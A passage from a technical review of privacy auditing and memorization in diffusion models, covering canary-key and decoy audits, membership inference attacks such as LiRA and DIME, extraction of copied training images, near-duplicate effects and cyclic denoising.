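However, the two sets of percentages come from different models. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 10,000 images, with some pictures and captions duplicated together. The similarity score was 0.663 without a countermeasure and between 0.555 and 0.639 with one. Kriplani and colleagues copied these reductions from the earlier work and compared them with border counts from their own model, which they fine-tuned on LAION-5K.

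The border counts also left little room for improvement. The published percentages imply a baseline of 55 hits at the strictest tolerance, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Erasing every trace of the keys would have lowered the count by about 9%, too little to distinguish from luck. The 5% rise was three more images. At a tolerance of 0.05, two of the methods lowered the count by about 6%, which would be roughly half of the excess over chance, but this could also be luck.

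The explanation may still be right, because the border test gives the model the whole picture, which probably identifies the image better than its caption does. But this experiment could not have detected a successful countermeasure, so it gives little reason to think that the four methods fail against pixel-level memorization. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that three of the four substantially reduce copying when the model generates a full image from a prompt.

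### Decoy keys

The chance calculation relies on an assumption about how the model guesses. An auditor could avoid that assumption by adding a decoy, a second random key that the model never trained on. The decoy would also turn the border test into an audit with a stated confidence level.

1. Draw two grays independently for every image. Toss a coin to decide which one becomes the border, and keep the other as the decoy.
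2. Train the model once, then let it fill in each border from the picture alone.
3. If exactly one of the two grays is within τ of the model's answer, guess that it was the border. Otherwise abstain.
4. Check the guesses against the coin tosses.

If the model has learned nothing about the borders, the decoy is as likely to match as the true key, whatever grays the model prefers. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 when one gray is replaced by the other, a guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The one-run audit of Steinke and colleagues has the same limit, so their theorem converts the number of correct guesses into an empirical ε. Keinan and colleagues' one-run auditor also uses a coin toss to choose between two versions of each record.

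The published counts allow a rough estimate of the lower bound on ε. With the 4-pixel border, the model matched 29.5% of the true keys to within 0.1. If it matched decoys 20% of the time, the highest rate expected by chance, an auditor with 5,000 images would make about 1,180 correct guesses and 705 wrong ones, which supports ε ≥ 0.4 at 95% confidence. With the 16-pixel border, the bound would be about 0.02.

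The auditor can draw the decoys after training because the keys are independent random numbers. A gray drawn later has the same distribution as one drawn earlier, so the auditor's test can tell which was in the border only by using the model. Anyone who has kept the list of keys can audit a model that has already been trained. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) uses a related idea to test how much a model reveals about training labels. It compares the real labels with substitutes from another model, so the auditor doesn't have to alter the training data. The substitutes must be hard to tell from real labels. Planted keys meet the equivalent requirement easily because the auditor chose their distribution.

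Random border colors also allow more canaries, because every training image can carry a key and the auditor does not have to leave any images out. This eases the limit that a small number of guesses puts on the result. In *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), the one-run audit got all 100 guesses right on an algorithm from which the researchers had removed the protective noise, but it could not reject a claimed ε of 4, because a procedure with that ε would do equally well about 17% of the time. Rejecting the claim at the 5% level would have required 166 correct guesses out of 166.

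More decoys per image would allow larger bounds, as in the one-of-K audit of Mahloujifar and colleagues. A model that recalls a gray level to within 0.005 distinguishes about 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. Beyond that number, extra decoys would often be too close to the true key to distinguish from it.

### What the ε would refer to

Both possible training sets contain the picture, so the audit bounds ε for replacing an example's key, not for adding or removing the image. A replacement counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the auditor should halve the bound before comparing it with the add/remove ε that standard software reports. The bound of 0.4 from the 4-pixel border would contradict only an add/remove claim below 0.2.

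Replacing a border is also a much smaller change than replacing a whole photograph. Pradhan and colleagues describe a similar special case, label privacy, in which only an example's label changes. If a model learned its training photographs but ignored their borders, a key audit could give a bound of zero even when the model's diffusion loss clearly shows which photographs it trained on.

Near-duplicates affect this audit less than a membership audit, because the photograph is always in the training set and a crop of it has a border of an unrelated gray. The crop may still lower the bound by making it harder for the model to match each picture to its gray. If several copies share one border, the auditor has to divide the bound by the number of copies, as with duplicated noise canaries.

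### Recognizing a picture without being able to draw it

Kriplani and colleagues argue that a model must have memorized an image if it recalls the image's border color far more reliably than chance. The border's shade of gray was random, so the model could only have found it by using features of the picture it had associated with that gray during training. They add that small alterations to the picture disrupt recall, which would rule out an association with general content such as "a dog on grass".

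The first part of the argument is sound, because recall above chance does require image-specific information in the weights. But this test supplies the whole picture, so the model only has to recognize it, whereas in the 2023 test the model had to produce half of the picture itself. A network that stored a short fingerprint of each picture next to its gray could recall every key without being able to draw any of the pictures. The sensitivity to small alterations, even if real, would show only that the fingerprint depends on exact pixels.

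The border also changes what the model learns. A model can lower its loss on most of a photograph by learning how photographs generally look, but it can lower its loss on a random border only by identifying the picture and memorizing its gray. The key therefore rewards memorization in a way the original photograph did not. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a similar effect when they blacked out the codes in their training screenshots. A model trained on bordered images may memorize more than it would without borders, though nobody appears to have measured the difference.

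Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, test reproduction more directly and without a planted key. For a given image, they search for a range of starting noise from which the model reliably produces that image. They describe the noise by a mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² for each of its values, and the score is its distance from the standard noise that the model normally starts with:

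½ Σ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1 )

A low score means fairly ordinary noise leads to the image, so a user might come across it by accident, while a high score means the model produces it only from very unusual noise. On a CIFAR-10 model, Ma and colleagues tried to tell 99 training images that had appeared among a million generated samples apart from 1,000 other training images. At a false positive rate of 1%, they found 90% of the 99 images with their score and 41% with the diffusion loss.

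This score is closer to what people mean by copying, but it cannot bound ε because it involves no coin toss and has no known chance rate. Ma and colleagues also found that some images outside the training set scored as more memorized than some inside it. They attribute this to the difference between a low loss and a close visual match.

An auditor could combine the two approaches by withholding the picture as well as the border, giving the model only the caption, and searching the results for the training image. A near-identical picture would be a copy in the ordinary sense. If each duplicate had a border in its own shade of gray, the color would also help show which duplicate the model had copied.

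## Membership inference and extraction on the same diffusion models

In their 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of members at an FPR of 1% using the membership test described earlier. They also searched about a million generated images and found copies of 1,280 training images, or about 2.5% of the dataset. Most of the images that the membership test could identify were therefore not copied in that sample.

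The membership test used models that receive a class label such as "bird", while the search used models that receive no label. Models without labels were only marginally harder to test for membership, so this difference explains little of the gap between the two figures.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test labels an image a member if its diffusion loss is below a single threshold used for all images. This misclassifies easy non-members, such as a picture of a clear sky, as members.

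The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) gives each image its own standard of comparison.

1. Train several extra models, called shadow models, on random halves of the data, so that about half of them trained on any given image.
2. Compute the image's loss under each shadow model.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the losses from models that trained on the image and another to the losses from models that did not.
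4. Compute the image's loss under the model being tested, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio is evidence of membership.

Suppose a crowded street scene has a loss of about 0.060 in models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and about 0.050 in models trained on it. A loss of 0.050 is then strong evidence that the scene was in the training set. A single threshold for all images would probably still classify it as not in the training set, because many pictures of sky that were not in the set have lower losses.

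The attack found far more members in diffusion models than in classifiers, where the best comparable result on CIFAR-10 was a TPR below 20% at an FPR of 1%. Nasr and colleagues suggest this is partly because diffusion models train for much longer. In their own models, the TPR rose from 5% after 5 million training examples (about 200 passes over 25,000 images) to 99% after 102 million. The figure of 71% therefore applies to models whose training stopped when their image quality was best.

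### Choosing the noise level

The attack needs a single loss for each image, so the attacker must choose a noise level. Nasr and colleagues tried all 1,000 and got the best results between steps 50 and 300. With the noise schedule given earlier, the mixture at step 50 is about 0.99 times the image plus 0.17 times the noise, and at step 300 it is 0.63 times the image plus 0.78 times the noise. They conjecture that with less noise the task is easy whether or not the model trained on the image, and with more noise it is too hard in both cases. They used step 100 in the remaining tests.

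Random variation in the loss matters most when the auditor allows few false positives. Averaging the loss over 20 draws of noise and both the picture and its mirror image raised the TPR from 7% to 44% at an FPR of 0.1%. The mirror image helps because the models trained on randomly flipped pictures.

The best noise level also depends on the test. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (Li, Chen and Fan, 2025) measures how consistent a model's noise predictions remain over several denoising steps. On CIFAR-10, the test's TPR at an FPR of 1% was 4% with noise at its usual strength, 31% at 0.15 times that strength and 16% at 0.05 times. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the main configuration found only 1.2% of members.

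### Membership tests without shadow models

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that training shadow models is feasible for 32-by-32 images but not for a model like Stable Diffusion. One alternative is to compare the canary with neighbors, which are similar images that the model did not train on. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains why these neighbors are hard to choose. A distant neighbor's score is a poor estimate of the score the canary would have had if left out of training, but a very close neighbor may also score like a member because the model trained on the canary.

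Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, derive a test from the ideal denoiser instead. As explained earlier, a perfectly trained model restores a noisy image to a weighted average of its training images, with the most weight on the closest. Let x be the image under test and Y a training image drawn at random with those weights. Leaving out a common scale factor, the expected squared distance between them splits exactly into two parts:

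E‖Y − x‖² = ‖E[Y] − x‖² + E‖Y − E[Y]‖²

The first part is the distance between the model's restoration and the image, which earlier attacks measure in various forms. The second, which Do and Alabi call crowding, is how much the contributing training images differ from one another. Suppose the training data are −1 and 1, and the candidate is 0. The restoration is the weighted average of the training data, which is 0, so the first part is zero and the candidate looks like a member. The second part is 1, which shows that the apparent match is an average of two other points.

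The attacker cannot see the weights but can estimate both parts from the model's noise predictions for the image and for slightly altered versions of it. This takes 2 to 31 passes through the network in the main experiments. The table compares the attack's TPR at 1% FPR with those of a plain loss threshold and SimA-MC, the strongest earlier method tested, which averages the size of the predicted noise.

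| Attack | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 1 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| SimA-MC | 10 | 17.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8% | 18.8% | 15.3% |

The ImageNet column is less reliable because the non-members come from ImageNetV2, a separate collection, so an attack may partly detect differences between the two collections. Li and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion has the same problem, since it takes members from the model's training data and non-members from another dataset, COCO. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) criticizes such evaluations. A canary audit avoids this problem because a coin toss decides which canaries are members.

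DIME's 51% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 71% from the likelihood-ratio attack, though the tests used different models. The lower rate would only slightly weaken a one-run audit. With 1,000 canaries, DIME's rates would produce about 254 correct guesses and 5 wrong ones, which supports ε ≥ 3.2, compared with the 3.5 calculated earlier for the shadow-model attack. The auditor would need extra canaries to tune the method, because Do and Alabi choose the noise level and the weighting of the two parts using images whose membership they know.

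The best settings may not carry over to larger models. DIME worked about equally well at many noise levels on the small models, but on the ImageNet model, which has about 16 times as many parameters, it worked best at low noise. Researchers have since proposed further attacks, including those in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026).

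### Counting copies on CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues generated 65,536 images from each of their 16 unlabeled models, 2²⁰ in total, and compared every image with the training set to look for copies. Plain pixel distance did not work because, even with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble one another whether or not the model has copied anything.

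They therefore divided the distance between a generated image x̂ and a training image x by a measure of how close other training images are:

ℓ(x̂, x) / (α · average ℓ from x̂ to its 50 closest training images)

With their α of 0.5, this ratio is below 1 when the distance to the training image is less than half the average distance to the 50 closest images. In one of their examples, a generated sky lay 0.06 from its closest training image, but many other skies were about as close. If the 50 closest averaged 0.07, the ratio would be 1.7. In another example, a real copy lay 0.07 from its original, while almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. If the average were 0.2, the ratio would be 0.7. With these averages, only the copy falls below 1, even though the sky is closer to its nearest training image.

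The closest matches by a calibrated distance can still be mostly blurry, plain pictures, as mentioned in the discussion of border colors. The correction can also miss copies of heavily duplicated images, because the duplicates are among the 50 closest images. In the example of the real copy, about two dozen near-duplicates in the training set would push the ratio above 1.

The count of 1,280 also pools 16 models, and different models may copy different images. A million samples from a single model contained fewer copies, 301 for OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model and 232 for the original model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel. Both models trained on all 50,000 images, so each copied about 0.5% of its training set. Nasr and colleagues trained their models on half as many images, which may have made them copy more.

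Some images are much easier to copy than others. Nasr and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that never receives the training images directly. It copied 361 images, including 244 of the 1,280 that the diffusion models copied. If both kinds of model copied images at random, they would have about ten in common.

### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

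For the large models, Nasr and colleagues tried to extract only the images they expected to succeed with, the 350,000 most-duplicated in Stable Diffusion's training set. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 images from it. They flagged a probable copy if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, since different starting noise normally leads to different pictures. To prevent shared gray backgrounds from causing false matches, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by their least similar pair of tiles.

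| Model (2023 results) | Images generated | Training images targeted | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 CIFAR-10 models | 1,048,576 | All 50,000 | 1,280 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 175 million | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 |
| Imagen | 500,000 | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |

The paper gives a total of 109 for Stable Diffusion, including 13 near-copies found by eye, though 94 and 13 add up to 107.

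The attack succeeded on 2.3% of the targeted images for Imagen and 0.03% for Stable Diffusion. The researchers conclude that Imagen memorizes more, but the comparison is uneven because they targeted the 1,000 most duplicated images for Imagen and the 350,000 most duplicated for Stable Diffusion, and the average image in the smaller group has more duplicates. The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen memorizes more, since Imagen copied a few of them and Stable Diffusion copied none.

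None of these rates applies to a typical training image or a typical user's prompt. They also describe models from 2022. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes an image layout that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized from online shopping pictures. Version 3.5 no longer reproduced the full layout, but its output still contained recognizable elements, such as a person in a particular pose. A count of near-identical copies would miss these elements.

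### Why duplicates can reverse the ranking

Most of the images copied from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the search targeted duplicated images. But even 100 copies are less than a millionth of the 160 million training images. In the membership tests on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the hardest images to identify were all duplicates.

One image can be both the easiest to extract and the hardest to identify as a member. Suppose a dataset contains picture A once and picture B as ten identical files, and a coin toss for each file decides whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor can tell perfectly whether the model trained on a picture, but not on how many copies of it.

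| | Picture A, one file | Picture B, ten files |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of files in training | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance that the model saw the picture although the tested file was left out | 0% | 99.8% |
| TPR for the tested file at an FPR of 1% | 100% | 1% |

The model trains on B about ten times as often as on A, so it is more likely to reproduce B. But a membership test on one file of B is no better than guessing, because at least one of the other nine files is almost certainly in the training set. Even if the auditor could count B's files exactly, the true positive rate would be only about 5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

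Even with an ideal denoiser, DIME's crowding measure could not distinguish a member from an excluded file that has an identical copy in the training set. The restoration would match the excluded file exactly, and the contributing images would not differ from one another, so both parts of the score would be zero, as they would be for a member.

*From Modes to Memories* provides evidence of the opposite pattern. Its fixed-point test, described earlier, separated images seen once from unseen ones with an AUC of only 0.528. Another measure in the same experiment was 0.028 for images that appeared once, 0.19 for those with eight copies and 0.15 for those with 800, so it distinguished duplicated images from single ones but did not increase steadily with the number of copies. These measures respond to duplicated images, which a file-level membership test misses, but miss images seen once, which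 that test can find.

However, nobody has published both rankings for the same duplicated images in one diffusion model. The evidence that membership inference is difficult comes from CIFAR-10, while the clearest link between duplication and copying comes from Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-10, removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining lowered the number of copied images from 1,280 to 986. This comparison is rough because Nasr and colleagues describe retraining one model, whereas the original count pooled 16. Still, the 986 copies show that a small model trained for many passes can reproduce many images that have no close duplicates in the training set.

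*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that text conditioning plays a role in copying comparable to that of duplication, and that models without prompts copy much less often. The number of duplicates of an image is therefore only a rough guide to whether a text-to-image model will copy it.

### Near-duplicates and false accusations

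The example with picture B used identical files, which are fairly easy to find and remove, but crops, recompressed versions and edited copies are harder. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such near-duplicates by training models with only the exact example, only its near-duplicates, both, or neither.

The usual membership test compares a model trained on the example with one trained on neither the example nor anything like it. The researchers set the test's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on news articles under those conditions. They then applied the test to articles that the language model had not trained on, though it had trained on near-duplicates of them. The test wrongly classified 99.7% of these articles as members.

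They also measured how well a test could distinguish each pair of conditions. The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

| Model | Exact example, no near-duplicates in training | Near-duplicates, exact example left out | Exact example, near-duplicates also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Language model, news articles | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

In both models, near-duplicates were easier to detect than the exact example. In the classifier, near-duplicates almost completely hid whether the exact image was also in the training data, while the language model retained some evidence of the exact text. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the same texts for both tasks, classification again hid the exact example and text prediction did not, so the training objective seems to cause the difference.

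A diffusion model might behave more like the language model, since its loss also depends on restoring every detail of the example. But it trains on images with heavy noise added, which hides small differences between near-duplicates. The experiment needs repeating on a diffusion model.

Automatically removing near-duplicates did not solve the problem for text. Liu and colleagues removed articles with at least 80% overlap by their measure and retrained. At a threshold set for a 5% FPR, the test still wrongly classified 92% of unseen articles as members when the remaining near-duplicates overlapped by 50% to 70%, and 99% when they overlapped by 70% to 80%. The rate was only 10% for paraphrases that shared the meaning but almost none of the wording.

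### Files, clusters and people

An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by deciding in advance what counts as a member and tossing one coin for each unit of that kind.

A file is the right unit for checking whether software provides differential privacy for single examples, but a file-level audit can mislead someone who wants to know whether a picture has leaked. Suppose a photographer asks a developer to delete a picture, and the developer removes one file but leaves nine copies under other names. An audit could correctly find that the removed file had almost no effect on the model, even though the model still reproduces the picture.

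For questions about copying, it is usually better to randomize clusters of near-duplicates than individual files. A single coin flip determines whether the whole cluster goes in, so an excluded picture has no copies in the training set to mask the result. In the example above, the auditor could then identify B as reliably as A. The resulting ε would describe the combined effect of ten files, so it would not be directly comparable with a guarantee for a single file.

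The auditor still has to decide where a cluster ends. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) treats all texts within a chosen distance of a training text as approximate members, and a distance of zero gives the ordinary definition of membership. In *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, Tao and Shokri (2024) ask whether the training data contain anything within a given range of a test image. They found that flipping the test images lowered the AUC of a standard attack on an image classifier by 20% when the classifier had not been trained on flipped images. A standard test can therefore miss a slightly altered member as well as wrongly flag a non-member.

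No single distance measure suits every purpose. An image with a person's face cropped out may keep most of the original pixels but reveal nothing about that person, and two portraits taken years apart may reveal the same identity even though few of their pixels are similar. Similarity also does not divide images into clear groups. An automatic method may put two pictures that look nothing alike in the same cluster because a series of small edits connects them.

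Tao and Shokri's range can also cover all of one person's data, and the test is then whether the model trained on any of it. This is closer to what a patient or an artist would want to know. An artist's whole portfolio may strongly influence a generator even if each picture has little effect, for example by teaching it a style. A test for near-identical copies would not detect that influence.

Testing whole contributions makes the audit larger and less precise. The auditor has to leave out everything by about half of the selected artists, including copies posted by other people. The auditor also makes only one guess per artist, so even 200 correct guesses for 200 artists could not establish an ε above about 4.2. A positive result also would not show which picture the model had learned from.

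The choice of unit also affects how researchers select non-members. In a separate experiment on celebrity photographs, Do and Alabi kept all photographs of each person on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a model that had learned a face from one photograph might recognize that face in a supposedly unseen one.

### From copies to membership, and back

Extraction can serve as a membership test in which the auditor generates many images and declares a picture a member if a near-identical copy appears. For OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model, this test would have a true positive rate of only 0.6%, since the search found 301 of 50,000 training images. But each positive result is far stronger evidence of membership than a low loss, provided that a model trained without the picture would almost never produce it.

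Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, apply this reasoning to text. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly. That requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorized the passage. For images, the auditor could check how often models trained without the picture produce an equally close match.

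*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) accepts as proof of training either the extraction of a substantial piece of data or a test on randomly chosen canaries. Ordinary membership inference does not qualify, because the accuser usually cannot reliably estimate how often the attack would wrongly flag an unseen example. Even extracting a copy of B would show only that the model trained on B or something nearly identical, not which of the ten files it used.

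In practice, identifying a text as training data does not show that the model can reproduce it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models to a language model trained once on about 7 million texts. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were members. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. The most extractable of the 713 would require about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing those tokens. They found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction.

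One reason is that a membership score measures how much training on an example changed the model, while extraction depends on how likely the trained model is to generate that example. As with the Smart Compose canary, training can make a text a thousand times more likely and still leave it far too unlikely to appear in the model's output.

A failed search for copies is weaker evidence than a successful one. The CIFAR-10 search drew about 65,000 samples from each model, so it would probably miss an image that a model reproduces once in a million samples. It also started every sample from ordinary random noise, and a memorized image can be hard to generate that way.

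## Images memorized but not yet generated

A search for copies can also fail because the model has not trained long enough to produce them. Verma and colleagues tested diffusion models at many checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, they counted the copies among generated images and measured how differently the model responded to training images and held-out images. The difference inside the model appeared before the copies did, which is their evidence for the latent memorization described earlier.

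### Basins around training images

Their measurements use the model's score field. (This "score" is unrelated to the score an auditor gives each canary.) For every possible picture x and noise level t, the field gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more probable under the model. It is the predicted noise, reversed and rescaled:

s(x, t) = −f(x, t) / √(1 − aₜ)

The model generates an image by following these directions as the noise level falls. Near a training photograph, they lead toward many plausible faces if the model has learned only what faces generally look like, but back to the photograph itself if the model has memorized it. A basin is the set of all pictures from which the directions lead to the same endpoint.

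To test for a basin, Verma and colleagues add a little noise to an image and choose 64 random points at a fixed distance from it, equal to 7.5% of the typical gap between a training image and its nearest neighbor. At each point they compute the cosine of the angle between the field and the direction away from the image. The average of the 64 values is the normalized score divergence. It is −1 if the field points straight at the image from every side, and near 0 if the field has no overall tendency to point inward or outward.

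They also estimate the basin's size by finding the largest amount of noise from which the model still restores the image in at least nine out of ten tries.

### From the first signal to the first copy

The main experiment trained a network with 16 million parameters on 1,024 faces from CelebA, reduced to 32-by-32 grayscale pictures. Each training step processed 512 images, or half the training set.

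| Training step | Passes over the data | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 22,500 | Loss on held-out images starts to rise |
| 65,000 | 32,500 | Score divergence separates members from held-out images |
| 90,000 | 45,000 | First copy appears among generated images |
| 155,000 | 77,500 | Copies exceed 1% of generated images |

When the researchers first find a copy depends partly on how many images they generate. If they find none among 10,000 images, the number they generated for CIFAR-10, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. The timing also depends on how they define a copy. They count an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Like the calibrated distance in the CIFAR-10 search, this rule can miss copies of images that appear more than once in the training set.

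The ordinary diffusion loss changed even earlier than the score divergence. Verma and colleagues did not use it as a signal because detecting the change requires the loss curve from the whole training run, which outsiders rarely have. A canary auditor can instead use a single checkpoint to compare the loss on canaries included in training by coin toss with the loss on those left out, so the loss might detect membership as early as the score divergence does.

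They also used the score divergence as a membership test on CelebA.

| Training step | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.522 | 3.5% |
| 115,000 | 0.887 | 31.5% |
| 200,000 | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| 430,000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the membership test becomes effective well before the generated images reveal memorization. The timing in the run with 1,024 faces fits this conclusion, but none of the four checkpoints falls between the separation at 65,000 steps and the first copy at 90,000. The table therefore contains no successful membership test on a model that had produced no copies. The test did succeed at 115,000 steps, when copies made up less than 1% of the output and the detection rates corresponded to an ε of about 3.4 before any correction for sampling error.

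Generated images had almost the same score divergence as training images for most of the run, including before the first copy. The researchers see this as an advantage, because generated images can stand in for members when an auditor has no access to the training set. But the field also points inward around new pictures that copy nothing, so an inward-pointing field is evidence of membership for a real photograph but not for a generated picture.

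### Why larger datasets delay copying

Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 512 and 2,048 faces. Both the separation and the first copies came later with more faces, and the separation began after about the same number of training steps per face in all three runs.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this rule for copying. The researchers trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 grayscale faces. The networks generated good faces after about 100,000 steps regardless of dataset size, but began copying only after about 300 steps per training image, which would be 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A larger dataset therefore gives a longer period of training in which the model generates good new images without copying.

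Larger datasets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire dataset at every step, which meant that each image had appeared equally often after a given number of steps, whatever the dataset's size. Less frequent repetition therefore doesn't seem to explain the delay, although a model that processes 512 images per step does return to each one less often when there are more of them.

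*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model of training. To memorize n images, a network has to learn a small inward-pointing field around each one. Roughly, each field reduces the loss on only one image, which makes up 1/n of the average loss, so the network learns it slowly when n is large. Features that all faces share reduce the loss on every image, so the network learns them equally fast whatever the dataset's size.

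Favero and colleagues also trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same starting noise. For much of training, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so what they had learned by then was evidently not specific to either set. Later their outputs diverged, and each model moved toward its own training images.

The rule also held for networks of about 500 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. Favero and colleagues used runs with at most 2,048 images to predict when memorization would begin with 16,384 images, and were off by 12%. They date the start of memorization from when training and held-out loss separate, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues date it from the first copies and find a consistent delay between the two events.

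Some models may never reach the copying stage. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, the network lacks the capacity to memorize however long it trains. For a model trained on 32,768 faces, the loss on held-out images was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

### Repeated noising and denoising

Score divergence can test only images the auditor already has, but cyclic denoising can search for basins from any starting picture. The auditor adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, has the model remove it, and repeats this with the result. If the picture reaches a deep enough basin, each cycle returns it to nearly the same image. Too much noise erases the picture, so each cycle produces an essentially new sample.

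Verma and colleagues prove how this works for a model that has memorized its training set perfectly. If a cycle starts at training image xᵢ, the probability that it ends at a different one is at most

½ Σ exp( −dᵢⱼ² / 8q ), with q = (1 − aₜ) / aₜ

The sum runs over all the other training images, and dᵢⱼ is the distance from xᵢ to image j. For a face whose nearest neighbor lies at the typical distance in a set of 2,048 CelebA faces, the bound is below one in a billion with the noise of step 100, but it exceeds 1 with the noise of step 400 and so guarantees nothing. The bound also guarantees little for near-duplicates, since a cycle that starts at one may easily end at the other.

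Real models fall between perfect memorization and none. The rise from 0.1% to over 30% copies mentioned earlier comes from a different run than the timeline above, one trained on 4,096 faces with another optimizer. A checkpoint from halfway to that point in training is better evidence of latent memorization, because ordinary sampling from it produced no copies, but after 500 cycles 9.8% of the pictures were copies. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on 8,192 images, the share rose from zero to 3.2%.

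These percentages count pictures that ended at a training image, not distinct training images, so a few deep basins could account for many of them. When the researchers also started cycles from the training images themselves, the share that counted as copies fell sharply from 100% because many pictures drifted away. Only some training images had basins stable enough to hold a picture.

A picture can also settle on an image that matches nothing in the training set. At an early CIFAR-10 checkpoint, 50.9% of the pictures did so, many of them ending as stripes or nearly uniform fields of color. The share fell to 16.0% at 83,000 steps and 1.0% at 200,000. Some of the stable images at 83,000 steps contained recognizable objects but matched no single training image. Stability therefore doesn't prove memorization, and an auditor still needs the training set or a set of candidate images to confirm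 a copy.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, which used the method before Verma and colleagues, describes similar featureless images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also describes a useful check for prompted models, cycling with a prompt and then removing it. After the prompt for the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz was removed, four of five pictures stayed on the memorized portrait for another 1,000 cycles. With a prompt for the cover of *Abbey Road*, the model settled on a varying picture in the cover's style, but lost it within a few cycles after the prompt was removed.

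### Finding memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion

Verma and colleagues also tested whether cycling could identify prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a training image. They used 500 prompts known to do this and 2,000 others. For each generated image, they calculated the difference between the score divergence with the prompt and without it. At a false positive rate of 1%, this difference identified 52.6% of the prompts that cause copying before cycling and 86.6% after 60 cycles.

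The comparison detector, a single-shot method from Wen and colleagues (2024), measures how much the prompt changes the model's noise prediction. It had a higher overall AUC (0.990 versus 0.944). The table gives both detectors' TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Source of the non-memorized prompts | After 60 cycles | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, the model's training data | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| COCO captions | 88.4% | 95.0% |
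| Lexica, a collection of user prompts | 89.2% | 97.6% |
| Random strings | 87.6% | 99.8% |
| All four | 86.6% | 83.8% |

The difference in the last row is small enough that it could be due to chance. Cycling does better in the LAION row, which is the most relevant to an auditor because both groups of prompts come from the training data. But cycling requires hundreds of denoising steps per picture, and 60 cycles gave the best result of the seven cycle counts tested on these prompts.

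Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain why the older detector works. At the first denoising step the input is pure noise, so without a prompt an ideal model can predict little more than the average of its training images. With the caption of a memorized image, it may already predict that image. If L is the model's expected loss on the image and its caption at that step, the probability that its prediction is within a distance r of the image is at least about

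1 − ( (1 − a) / a ) · L / r²

where a is the value of aₜ at the noisiest step. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the factor (1 − a)/a is about 210, so the guarantee requires an extremely low loss. A low loss at the moderate noise levels that membership tests use does not meet this condition.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that prompt-based detectors do not work on models that take no prompts. Researchers had chosen the 500 prompts in the Stable Diffusion test because they produced copies, so the test does not measure early detection. In one case, the first picture from such a prompt did not resemble the training image, but cycling then reached it. Cycling can therefore succeed where a particular sample fails, though another sample from the same prompt might have been a copy anyway.

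### Early warning or false alarm

If a canary audit gives a high empirical ε for a generator but a search of its output finds no copies, the auditor may have detected memorization before the model generated a copy, or the model may never generate one.

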